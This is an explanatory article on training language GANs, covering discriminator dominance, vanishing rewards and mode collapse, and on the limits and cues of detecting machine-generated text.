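# Discriminator Dominance, Vanishing Rewards and Mode Collapse in Language GANs

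## What is a language GAN, and how does its training go wrong?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces samples. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell those samples from real data, and the generator learns from the discriminator's scores. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and tried it on images. In a language GAN, the generator is a language model, and the discriminator's score for a piece of text is the generator's reward.

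Researchers built many language GANs from 2016 on, and most were hard to train. The idea returned in 2025 with much larger models. By then, developers routinely trained language models on a learned score by another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the score comes from a model of human preferences, which usually stays fixed while the language model trains.

### How a language model writes

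A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The standard way to fit such a model is likelihood training, which adjusts the parameters to give real text high probability. *Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) gives the textbook form, in which the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of each real token, given the real tokens before it. The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the real next token a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

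Lowering the softmax temperature $\alpha$ makes a trained model's text safer but less varied, without retraining. The network computes a raw score $s_i$ for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i \propto \exp(s_i/\alpha)$. If two candidate words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) prints samples from one news model at four temperatures. At 2.0 the syntax was broken. At 1.0 the sentences were grammatical but wandered, and at 0.7 they read like news copy. At 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, both samples were the same sentence about a company's shares rising 1.5 percent.

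### The adversarial objective

In likelihood training a model only ever continues real text, but in use it must continue its own, and Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, described how models of the time rarely recovered once they had written an unlikely beginning. An adversarial objective removes this mismatch, known as exposure bias, because the discriminator scores text that the generator wrote by itself. (With hindsight, Caccia and colleagues judged exposure bias a smaller problem than the complications of GAN training.)

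Write $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. The two networks then play this game:

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The discriminator raises the expression by scoring real text high and generated text low, while the generator lowers it by producing text that scores high.

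For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form. A single text $x$ contributes $p_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$, and setting the derivative to zero gives the maximum:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The optimal discriminator scores a sentence by comparing how often it occurs in real text with how often the generator produces it. A sentence three times as common in real text as in the generator's output scores 0.75, and one that only the generator produces scores 0. Grammar and sense affect the score only through these frequencies, so a good sentence still scores badly if the generator overuses it.

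When the two distributions match, $D^*$ is ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the game's only solution, because against an optimal discriminator the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. Their convergence proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, but neither condition holds in real training.

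### From score to reward

In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient flows back through the image to the generator and indicates how to adjust each pixel, for example by making it slightly brighter. A text generator instead samples discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts because no word is "cat" plus a little. Ordinary backpropagation needs every step to change smoothly, so it stops at the sampling step. Huszár listed this in 2015 as an unsolved obstacle to adversarial training on discrete data.

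The usual way round it comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gradient trains a model on rewards that it cannot differentiate. With $R(x)$ as the reward and $\theta$ as the generator's parameters, the rule is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

In practice this means drawing samples, scoring each one, and changing its log-probability in proportion to its score minus a baseline $b$. If $b$ is the average reward, samples that beat the average become more likely and the rest less likely. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but removes a lot of noise. In *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018), a learned baseline cut the variance of the gradient estimates by an order of magnitude.

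A text generator gets less information from the discriminator than an image generator does. An image generator gets a direction in which to change every pixel, whereas a text generator gets one reward per sample and has to work out how to change by comparing the rewards of different samples. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 0.3 to every reward would give it no new information.

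### SeqGAN, step by step

Most later work followed *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Its generator is a small recurrent network and its discriminator is a convolutional network. For the main experiment, a third network with random weights generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens to serve as the "real" text. Because the experimenters knew this network's probabilities exactly, they could compute how plausible any generated sequence was.

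1. Pretrain the generator on the real sequences by likelihood training.
2. Sample from the generator, mix the samples with real sequences, and pretrain the discriminator to tell them apart.
3. Let the generator write a complete sequence and compute a reward for each of its tokens. The discriminator can judge only finished sequences, so the reward for token $t$ comes from rollouts: keep the first $t$ tokens, let the generator complete the sequence $N$ times, and average the discriminator's scores for the completions. The last token needs no rollout.
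4. Update the generator by policy gradient, with each token's own average as its reward.
5. Draw fresh samples, pair them with an equal number of real sequences, and retrain the discriminator. Return to step 3.

Rollouts estimate a separate reward for each word in a sentence. Suppose the generator has written "The company's shares rose" and the next word might be "sharply" or "purple". Three completions after "sharply" score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, an average of 0.4, while completions after "purple" average 0.03, so "purple" gets a much lower reward. If the whole sentence received a single score, "company" and "shares" would get the same low reward as "purple". Rollouts take a lot of computation because every position needs its own batch of completions. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) dropped them and trained a recurrent discriminator that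 scores the text after every token.

Training was sensitive to the balance between steps 4 and 5. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each round of discriminator training, the generator improved quickly at first, but then the out-of-date discriminator began to give it misleading rewards. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator after every generator epoch. SeqGAN scored 8.74 on their plausibility measure, against 9.04 for plain likelihood training (lower is better), but Caccia and colleagues later objected that this measure ignores variety.

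Recent work still uses this loop, with larger models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5-Chat, whose answers take the place of real text. The discriminator scores whole answers, without rollouts, and the policy gradient compares each score with the average for eight answers to the same prompt. The discriminator learns by comparing an answer from GPT-5-Chat with one from the model being trained, and its score is an unbounded number instead of a probability. The literature often calls this kind of discriminator a critic.

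*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) uses $D$ itself as the reward, as SeqGAN does, but multiplies it by a pass-or-fail check, such as whether a bug fix passes its tests. The paper also shows that, with an optimal discriminator, maximising the average of $D$ minimises the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. A SeqGAN-style generator is therefore trained to minimise a slightly different divergence from the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the original GAN theory.

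### Covering everything or keeping to what is safe

A generator that cannot match real text exactly has to err somewhere, and the choice of divergence decides which errors are cheap. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and the order matters. Likelihood training minimises the forward version, with real text as $P$ and the model as $Q$. The average runs over real text, so the model pays heavily for anything real that it almost never produces. The reverse version swaps the roles and averages over the model's own output. It punishes the model for writing things that are rare in real text and charges little for leaving things out.

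A corpus might contain 49.5% weather reports, 49.5% film reviews and 1% garbled mixtures of both. One model might produce all three kinds equally often, while another might produce weather reports 98% of the time and each of the other kinds 1% of the time.

| | Spread-out model | Weather model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The spread-out model scores better under forward KL, even though a third of its output is garbage, while the weather model scores better under reverse KL, even though it almost never produces film reviews. Huszár argued that reverse KL is closer to what people want when they judge samples one at a time, since someone reading a single weather report can't tell that the film reviews are missing.

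In theory, a GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from a half-and-half blend of the two and behaves somewhere between forward and reverse KL. *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the loss of variety in language GANs to the divergence's reverse-KL component. But that component compares the model with the blend rather than with real text alone, which softens it considerably. In the example above, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for the spread-out model (0.11 against 0.19). In an illustration of Huszár's, which fitted a simple bell curve to more complicated data, it behaved more like reverse KL, so the theoretical objective alone doesn't determine which kind of KL a GAN will resemble.

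Chi and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which a student with a single-peaked distribution imitated a teacher with several peaks over the outputs 0 to 9. Likelihood training spread the student across all the outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on the peaks it could reach. They counted this concentration as an advantage, and it may well be one when a small model copies a large one.

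### Three failures

Discriminator dominance is the state in which the discriminator recognises nearly all generated text, whatever the generator does. Chi and colleagues saw a mild case when they skipped the round of likelihood training that normally comes before the adversarial stage. Early in training, the discriminator could easily tell the 7-billion-parameter student's answers from the teacher's. The student's final score on their main test was 49.7, compared with 50.8 when that round was included. Imitating the teacher's answers without a discriminator scored 49.2, so skipping the round removed most of the gain from adversarial training.

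A reward signal vanishes when rewards differ so little between samples that they give the generator no usable direction. Yu and colleagues produced this condition by stopping SeqGAN's pretraining after 20 epochs, when likelihood training needed about 150 to converge. The generator was still choosing tokens almost at random, nearly every choice earned the same low reward, and adversarial training improved it only slowly and erratically. Discriminator dominance often causes vanishing rewards, but it can also occur without them. A discriminator that scores one fake at 0.01 and another at 0.2 has classified both correctly, and the difference between the scores still gives the generator a direction for improvement. Older papers tend to treat the two conditions as one. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) uses "reward sparsity"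 for the whole process in which the discriminator learns faster than the generator and the generator ends up with hardly any reward.

Mode collapse occurs when the generator narrows its output to a small part of the variety found in real text. A collapsed sample of film-review text from Fedus and colleagues begins "It is a very funny film that is very funny". If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator gets the highest average reward by always repeating the single best-scoring sentence. Retraining the discriminator should stop this, because once a sentence is fifty times as common in generated text as in real text, its optimal score drops to about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore warned in 2014 against training the generator for too long between discriminator updates, and called the resulting collapse "the Helvetica scenario". Language GANs do alternate the updates, but when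 Caccia and colleagues ran the official code for the published systems, they found most of it prone to extreme mode collapse.

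## Why is generated text so easy to tell from real text?

The accuracy of the best possible discriminator depends only on how far the generator's distribution is from that of real text. Even a good language model's word probabilities are slightly off at almost every word, and over a few hundred words these small errors can add up and make detection nearly certain.

### The best possible classifier

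Suppose half the texts are real and half are generated, and the classifier can compute the exact probability of any text under both distributions. Its best rule is to label a text real if the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{real}}(x)/p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ is above 1 and generated if it is below 1. Thresholding the optimal discriminator's score $D^*(x)$ at ½ gives the same rule.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out how often this rule fails. For any given text, the mistakes come from the less likely source, so the total error is half the overlap between the two distributions:

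$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{p_{\text{real}}(x),\, p_{\text{gen}}(x)\} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_{\text{real}}(x) - p_{\text{gen}}(x)|$$

The best accuracy any classifier can reach is ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated text. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common.

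The weather model from the previous section wrote weather reports 98% of the time, while real text contained them 49.5% of the time. The total variation distance between the model's text and real text is 0.485, so a classifier that labels every weather report as generated and everything else as real is right 74% of the time, even if the generated reports are perfectly written.

### Small differences add up

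Suppose real text is a string of independent bits, each 1 with probability 0.50, and the generator produces a 1 with probability 0.55. The total variation distance for one bit is 0.05, so a discriminator that sees one bit can reach at most 52.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing. For longer strings, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of ones, so the best rule is to call a string generated if more than about 52.5% of its bits are ones.

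| Bits | Ones expected, real | Ones expected, generated | Standard deviation | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 69% |
| 400 | 200 | 220 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 880 | 20 | 98% |

The gap between the expected counts of 1s grows in proportion to the string's length, but the random spread grows only with the square root of the length. If the generator's error were halved, so that it produced a 1 with probability 0.525, the classifier could still reach the same accuracy with strings four times as long.

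Likelihood training would have to be extraordinarily precise to close such a gap. Its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by the forward KL divergence, which adds up over the tokens of a text. *Uncertainty in Authorship*, a 2025 paper on the limits of detection, connects this divergence to detection through Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. To guarantee by this route that no classifier exceeds 60% accuracy, the divergence for a whole text must stay below 0.08, which for a text of 500 tokens leaves 0.00016 per token. For comparison, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained a news generator called Grover whose largest version had a loss of about 2.2 per token. Much of that loss comes from the unpredictability of the news itself, and an excess of less than a ten-thousandth of it would be invisible on a training curve.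 (The inequality works in one direction only. A larger divergence permits detection but doesn't guarantee it.)

Words are not independent bits. Schnell points out that extra text never makes the best classifier less accurate, but it may not make it much more accurate either. If a generator differed from people only in its choice of opening word, reading the next 500 words would not help the classifier.

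In practice, longer texts do seem easier to identify as real or generated. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a discriminator to judge news summaries after every token. Its accuracy rose from 65% after one token to 98% after 140. Some of that rise may be due to a difference in length. Human-written summaries averaged about 61 tokens and generated ones were longer, so a summary that reaches 140 tokens is more likely to be generated.

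Exposure bias may also make longer texts easier to detect. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect by comparing ordinary generated text with text in which the generator chose each token based on real preceding tokens. The discriminator's accuracy grew faster with length on the ordinary text, as expected if errors compound. But the discriminator also did well on the other text, so exposure bias is only part of the explanation.

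### Why the discriminator has the easier job

A classifier can identify generated text by a single reliable flaw, so a generator has to get every word right. If it makes a recognisable slip at 1% of its tokens, only 13% of its 200-token texts will have none. Trying to avoid mistakes may also create a flaw. Zellers and colleagues got their most convincing articles from Grover by never sampling the least probable tokens, which together held about 4% of the probability at each step. If Grover's probabilities are accurate, a person would avoid all such tokens in a 200-token text with probability $0.96^{200}$, or about 0.03%, so a text of that length without any is almost certainly generated.

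Learning to classify can also take much less data than learning to write. When Scialom and colleagues moved their summariser from news to Reddit posts, a new discriminator needed only 1,000 examples to reach 82.5% accuracy at the first token, though the task was easy because the generator had never trained on Reddit. Against the largest Grover model, a discriminator trained on 16 to 256 of the model's articles stayed near 50% accuracy. Adding articles from a smaller Grover model raised accuracy to around 78%, and training on thousands of articles from the largest model raised it to about 92%. In a language GAN, the generator supplies as many fresh examples as the discriminator needs.

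Real text, by contrast, is limited. One of the standard datasets that Zhou and colleagues used has 10,000 image captions for training. A large enough discriminator can memorise all of them and label everything else fake. Its accuracy on the training data would then be almost perfect even against a flawless generator, because the generator's new captions would rarely match any of the 10,000. In effect, the discriminator has learned the distance between the generator and a list of captions, which is close to 1 for any generator that writes new captions. High accuracy is evidence against the generator only if the discriminator also classifies real captions it has never seen as real.

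### Does detection have a limit?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection would become less reliable as language models improved. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random generated text gets a higher "machine" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Whatever threshold a detector uses, the share of generated texts it catches can exceed the share of real texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates gives

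$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$$

If the total variation distance between real and generated text is 0.2, the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. A detector used to accuse students of cheating needs a much larger distance, at least 0.89 if it is to catch 90% of generated essays while wrongly flagging only 1% of human-written ones.

The bound is mathematically sound, but the prediction also assumes that better models have a smaller total variation distance from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues called this assumption intuitive and hard to verify, and supported it with two experiments. In the first, larger networks came closer to an artificial source that produced sequences of three tokens. In the second, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group, and found that larger GPT-2 models came closer to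 real web text. But this grouping discards most of the information that could distinguish two texts, and merging categories can never increase the total variation distance. The second experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly the full distance falls, or whether it falls at all.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine more than one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. The total variation distance for $n$ independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, and reliable detection needs on the order of $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$ samples, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the distance for a single sample. For the bits above, $1/0.05^2$ is 400, the length at which accuracy reached 84%. The detector needs more samples if they depend on one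 another, because each adds less new information.

Their experiments are less convincing than their theorem. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Their estimate of the best possible AUROC also rose, from 58% using single words to 97% using six-word sequences. But they had only 500 human and 500 generated passages per dataset. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection that small, so two sets of *human* passages would also look almost completely different by this measure. Some of the rise in the estimate is probably an artefact, for much the same reason that a discriminator can memorise its training captions.

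Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, and the example with bits supports this. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound limits a detector's AUROC to 0.55 for one bit and 0.999 for a string of 1,600, so it already accounts for length. The remaining dispute is over whether, in practice, generated text becomes more like human text faster than detectors can gather evidence. A typical language GAN's discriminator scores one text at a time, so it can't collect more samples before giving a reward, but longer texts still help it.

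### Measured accuracies

*ColdGANs* cites the Grover and summarisation studies for its statement that discriminators tell generated text from human text with around 97% accuracy. That figure is neither study's main result, and it fairly summarises what discriminators achieved under good conditions, but not in a typical case. In the summarisation study, accuracy reached 98%, but only for the longest summaries. In the Grover study, the largest discriminator identified 91.6% of single articles correctly against the largest generator. Its accuracy rose to 98.8% when it had to pick the generated article from a pair, one real and one generated, with the same headline and other details. Zellers and colleagues also mention accuracies of up to 98% on single articles with more training examples.

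The discriminator's size relative to the generator's made a large difference. The table gives the accuracy of Grover discriminators on single articles, with the generator's sampling tuned to make detection as hard as possible for each discriminator.

| Discriminator parameters | 1.5 billion-parameter generator | 355 million | 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
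| 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

When the generator and discriminator were the same size, the discriminator was right about 90% of the time, whether both were small or both were large. Making the generator twelve times larger than the discriminator lowered accuracy to 71%, still well above chance.

Seven years later, generators are much better, but detection is still reliable. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, averaging about 750 words each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt, and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram. Many of the datasets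 were public and could have been in Gemini's training data, but on 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

This counts against the prediction that better models would be harder to detect. Developers no longer train their models only to imitate human text. They also tune them towards a preferred way of answering, which probably gives the text a recognisable style and makes it easier to detect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

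Other recent tests give much lower figures. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) compared detectors on 32,000 texts, and the best had an AUROC of 0.742. In *WaveDetect* (2026), a detector built on the language model RoBERTa averaged 0.60 across 11 generators and scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, on one it had not been trained on.

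Much of the difficulty in detecting generated text comes from unfamiliar generators, and changing how a familiar generator samples can have the same effect. In the *ColdGANs* experiments, Scialom and colleagues trained a discriminator on summaries sampled at temperature 1. It gave such summaries an average probability of 23% of being human-written. When the same generator always picked its most probable token instead, the average rose to 76%, close to the 79% for human-written summaries. A discriminator in a language GAN rarely encounters such a change, because it is continually retrained on the latest output of the one generator it has to recognise.

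## Which cues does a discriminator rely on?

A discriminator learns whatever separates the real texts from the generated ones in its training data. That could be a contradiction in the plot or, just as easily, the number of words, the use of bullet points or how often "overall" appears. The cue matters in a language GAN because the generator increases its reward by changing whatever the discriminator relies on. Most of the evidence comes from studies of detectors, which do the same job as a discriminator but don't train a generator.

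### Predictable words

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that runs a text through a language model and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, those in the top 100 yellow, those in the top 1,000 red and the rest purple. An example from the language model GPT-2 was almost entirely green and yellow. Human authors used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generators did. A simple classifier given only the number of words in each band had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one that counted the words themselves. The test used only 50 articles from each of six sources. Seeing the colours raised 35 students' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

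*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test, with 250,000 passages of web text and 250,000 GPT-2 passages for each sampling method. It compares sampling from the model's full distribution with two ways of cutting off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the *k* most probable tokens, here 40. Nucleus sampling allows only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, here 96%. The table gives accuracy on 192-token passages for BERT (a pretrained language model, fine-tuned here as a classifier), for a classifier that only counts words, and for university students who had practised on ten examples.

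| Sampling method | BERT | Word counts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Full distribution | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the classifiers. Cutting off unlikely tokens removes the odd word choices that people notice, but it leaves too many common words, which a classifier can detect by counting. The students were better at catching errors of meaning, such as a passage that described Atlanta as the information hub of "the nation's capital". A generator that learns to fool a discriminator therefore won't necessarily improve in ways readers would notice.

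Ippolito and colleagues also repeated GLTR's rank test and got an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56. They attributed the difference to the choice of human text. Theirs resembled GPT-2's training data, while Gehrmann and colleagues had used children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts, so the earlier classifier may have partly detected genre. This can't be the whole explanation, because no generated word in top-k text ranks below 40th, while people often use lower-ranked words. Counting ranks should therefore have easily separated generated text from human text.

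Generated text can also be either more or less predictable than human text. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al.) found that articles sampled from Grover's full distribution were less predictable to Grover than human-written news, and that the gap widened as the articles went on. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found that newer models' text is more predictable than people's. Detectors that assumed the older pattern gave the wrong answers, but reversing their scores brought the AUROC to about 0.91.

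A discriminator that resembles the generator can detect some of these cues more easily. Against the largest Grover generator, a Grover discriminator with 355 million parameters was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a BERT model of similar size. Zellers and colleagues suggested that Grover was better at locating the point where the generator had cut off unlikely tokens because its own predictions were similar to the generator's. Language GANs can easily have this advantage. In recent work by Damani and colleagues, for example, the discriminator and generator start as copies of the same model.

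### Vocabulary, grammar and repetition

Chat models have recognisable vocabularies. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by chance. A discriminator has the same task when it compares a model with another model rather than with a person, as in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where smaller models learned to imitate GPT-5-Chat.

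Many of the phrases most useful for identifying a model were transitions. GPT-4o favoured "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A simple classifier that counted single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy, and the first token of an answer was enough for about 50%. Models can pick up these habits from training data. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance for this two-way choice is 50%.

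Other studies compare models with people:

- **Grammar.** In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which chat models used present participial clauses ("The company cut its prices, boosting sales") two to five times as often as people.
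- **Favourite words.** In the same comparison, GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people.
- **Repetition.** *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people drew on a larger stock of both words and phrases. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in a large collection of model text and 870 times in its human counterpart.

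A model's writing habits persist even when it is asked to write like someone else. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated the reviews of particular people, but a two-dimensional map of the results still grouped the reviews by model, though such maps can exaggerate the separation between groups. The cues are much weaker when a model has only revised a person's text. For scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.65 for a classifier based on vocabulary and grammar.

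Even weak cues can be informative across a large collection. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) looked for words that had suddenly become more common and estimated that language models had processed at least 10% of that year's biomedical abstracts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned this approach into an estimate of the full share. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", while the trend from before ChatGPT predicted 33%. Let $\beta$ be the share of abstracts written with a model's help, and suppose that every one of them contained the word. Then

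$$0.50 = 0.33\,(1-\beta) + \beta, \qquad \beta \approx 0.25$$

The 25% figure is a minimum, since some assisted abstracts must lack the word. Combining many marker words raised the estimate to 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. If scientists have started to use these words more in their own writing, the estimates are too high.

The word "these" is almost no evidence that a model helped with a particular abstract, because a third of abstracts would have contained it anyway. A discriminator has to classify each text individually, so it needs to combine many such cues.

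### Separating wording from meaning

Sun and colleagues tested which kinds of information were enough to identify a model. They altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
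| Formatting only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The classifier reaches 89% accuracy on text whose words have been shuffled. Shuffling destroys grammar and coherence but leaves every word count unchanged, so a model's choice of words is enough for that accuracy. Headings, bold text and lists alone are enough for 73%, but high accuracy doesn't depend on them. In a separate test with four smaller models, asking for plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%.

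Length isn't necessary for telling models from people either. Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with a model answer within 20% of its word count, and their fine-tuned classifiers still had AUROCs of at least 0.994. But matching for length can leave other shortcuts. In one of their two datasets, the model had to stop after 150 tokens, so many of its answers probably broke off mid-sentence.

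Sun and colleagues took the results for paraphrases and translations as evidence that models' answers also differ in meaning. But a paraphrase usually makes the same points as the original, in the same order and at a similar length, so a classifier could still use the structure. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that paraphrasing changes style much more than content and pulls the text towards the paraphraser's style. This shift in style probably didn't help Sun and colleagues' classifier, since they used one model to rewrite all the answers.

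The summaries are a better test of meaning because they remove most of the original wording, length and layout. Accuracy on them is 58.1%, far below 97.1% but far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the models probably differ in which points they make and how much detail they give. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) removes even more of the style to compare research ideas from people and models. It reduces both to three-paragraph summaries, then paraphrases them in four more rounds.

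These experiments show which cues are available, but not which ones the original classifier used. Word choice, formatting and content all identify the model to some extent, so a classifier trained on the full answers could have relied on any of them.

Researchers have tested coherence less directly. On GPT-2's nucleus samples, BERT was 81% accurate and the word counter was 60% accurate, so something beyond word counts helped BERT. It could have been grammar or common phrases rather than the logic of a passage. Zellers and colleagues thought their discriminators relied mainly on statistical patterns and did not check an article's claims against evidence.

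### Detectors as measuring instruments

A detector's accuracy depends on the texts used to test it. Baidya and colleagues' classifiers were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but all of them got worse in a new domain. One of Ippolito and colleagues' detectors identified 90% of passages correctly when the generated ones came from top-k sampling, as in its training. When the generated ones were sampled from the full distribution instead, it scored 44%, worse than guessing. It had probably learned to detect an excess of common words, which the new passages didn't have.

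In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated text with 37 sampling settings and found that a detector trained on one setting often failed on others. Training on a mixture of settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on all of them. When they kept the generated texts but replaced the human ones with news articles from a different collection, average accuracy fell to 72%. The detector must therefore have relied partly on peculiarities of the human texts in its training data.

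Classifiers that only have to tell models apart seem to transfer better. When Sun and colleagues trained such a classifier on answers to one set of prompts and tested it on answers to another, accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%. Text from a single model is fairly consistent, whereas "human" text comes from many thousands of writers and many kinds of publication.

*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* uses a method from educational testing to describe such differences. It treats each text as an exam question and each of 14 detectors as a student. It then uses the right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each text is, how well it separates strong detectors from weak ones, and how each detector performs on five underlying abilities. The detectors' strengths varied between scientific abstracts, stories, news and reviews in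 ways that a single ranking did not show.

In a language GAN, the real texts normally come from one dataset throughout training, so nothing discourages the discriminator from relying on that dataset's peculiarities. In a study by Ippolito and colleagues, students sometimes mistook human passages for generated ones because the passages contained remnants of web pages, such as stray formatting. If a generator produced fewer of these remnants than the real data contained, a discriminator could treat them as a sign of real text and reward the generator for adding more.

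### A shallow cue as a reward

Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories, using a discriminator's score and a quality score from another model. When the discriminator received the full stories, it relied heavily on a shallow cue, their length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier and the stories got higher quality scores when the discriminator received only a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

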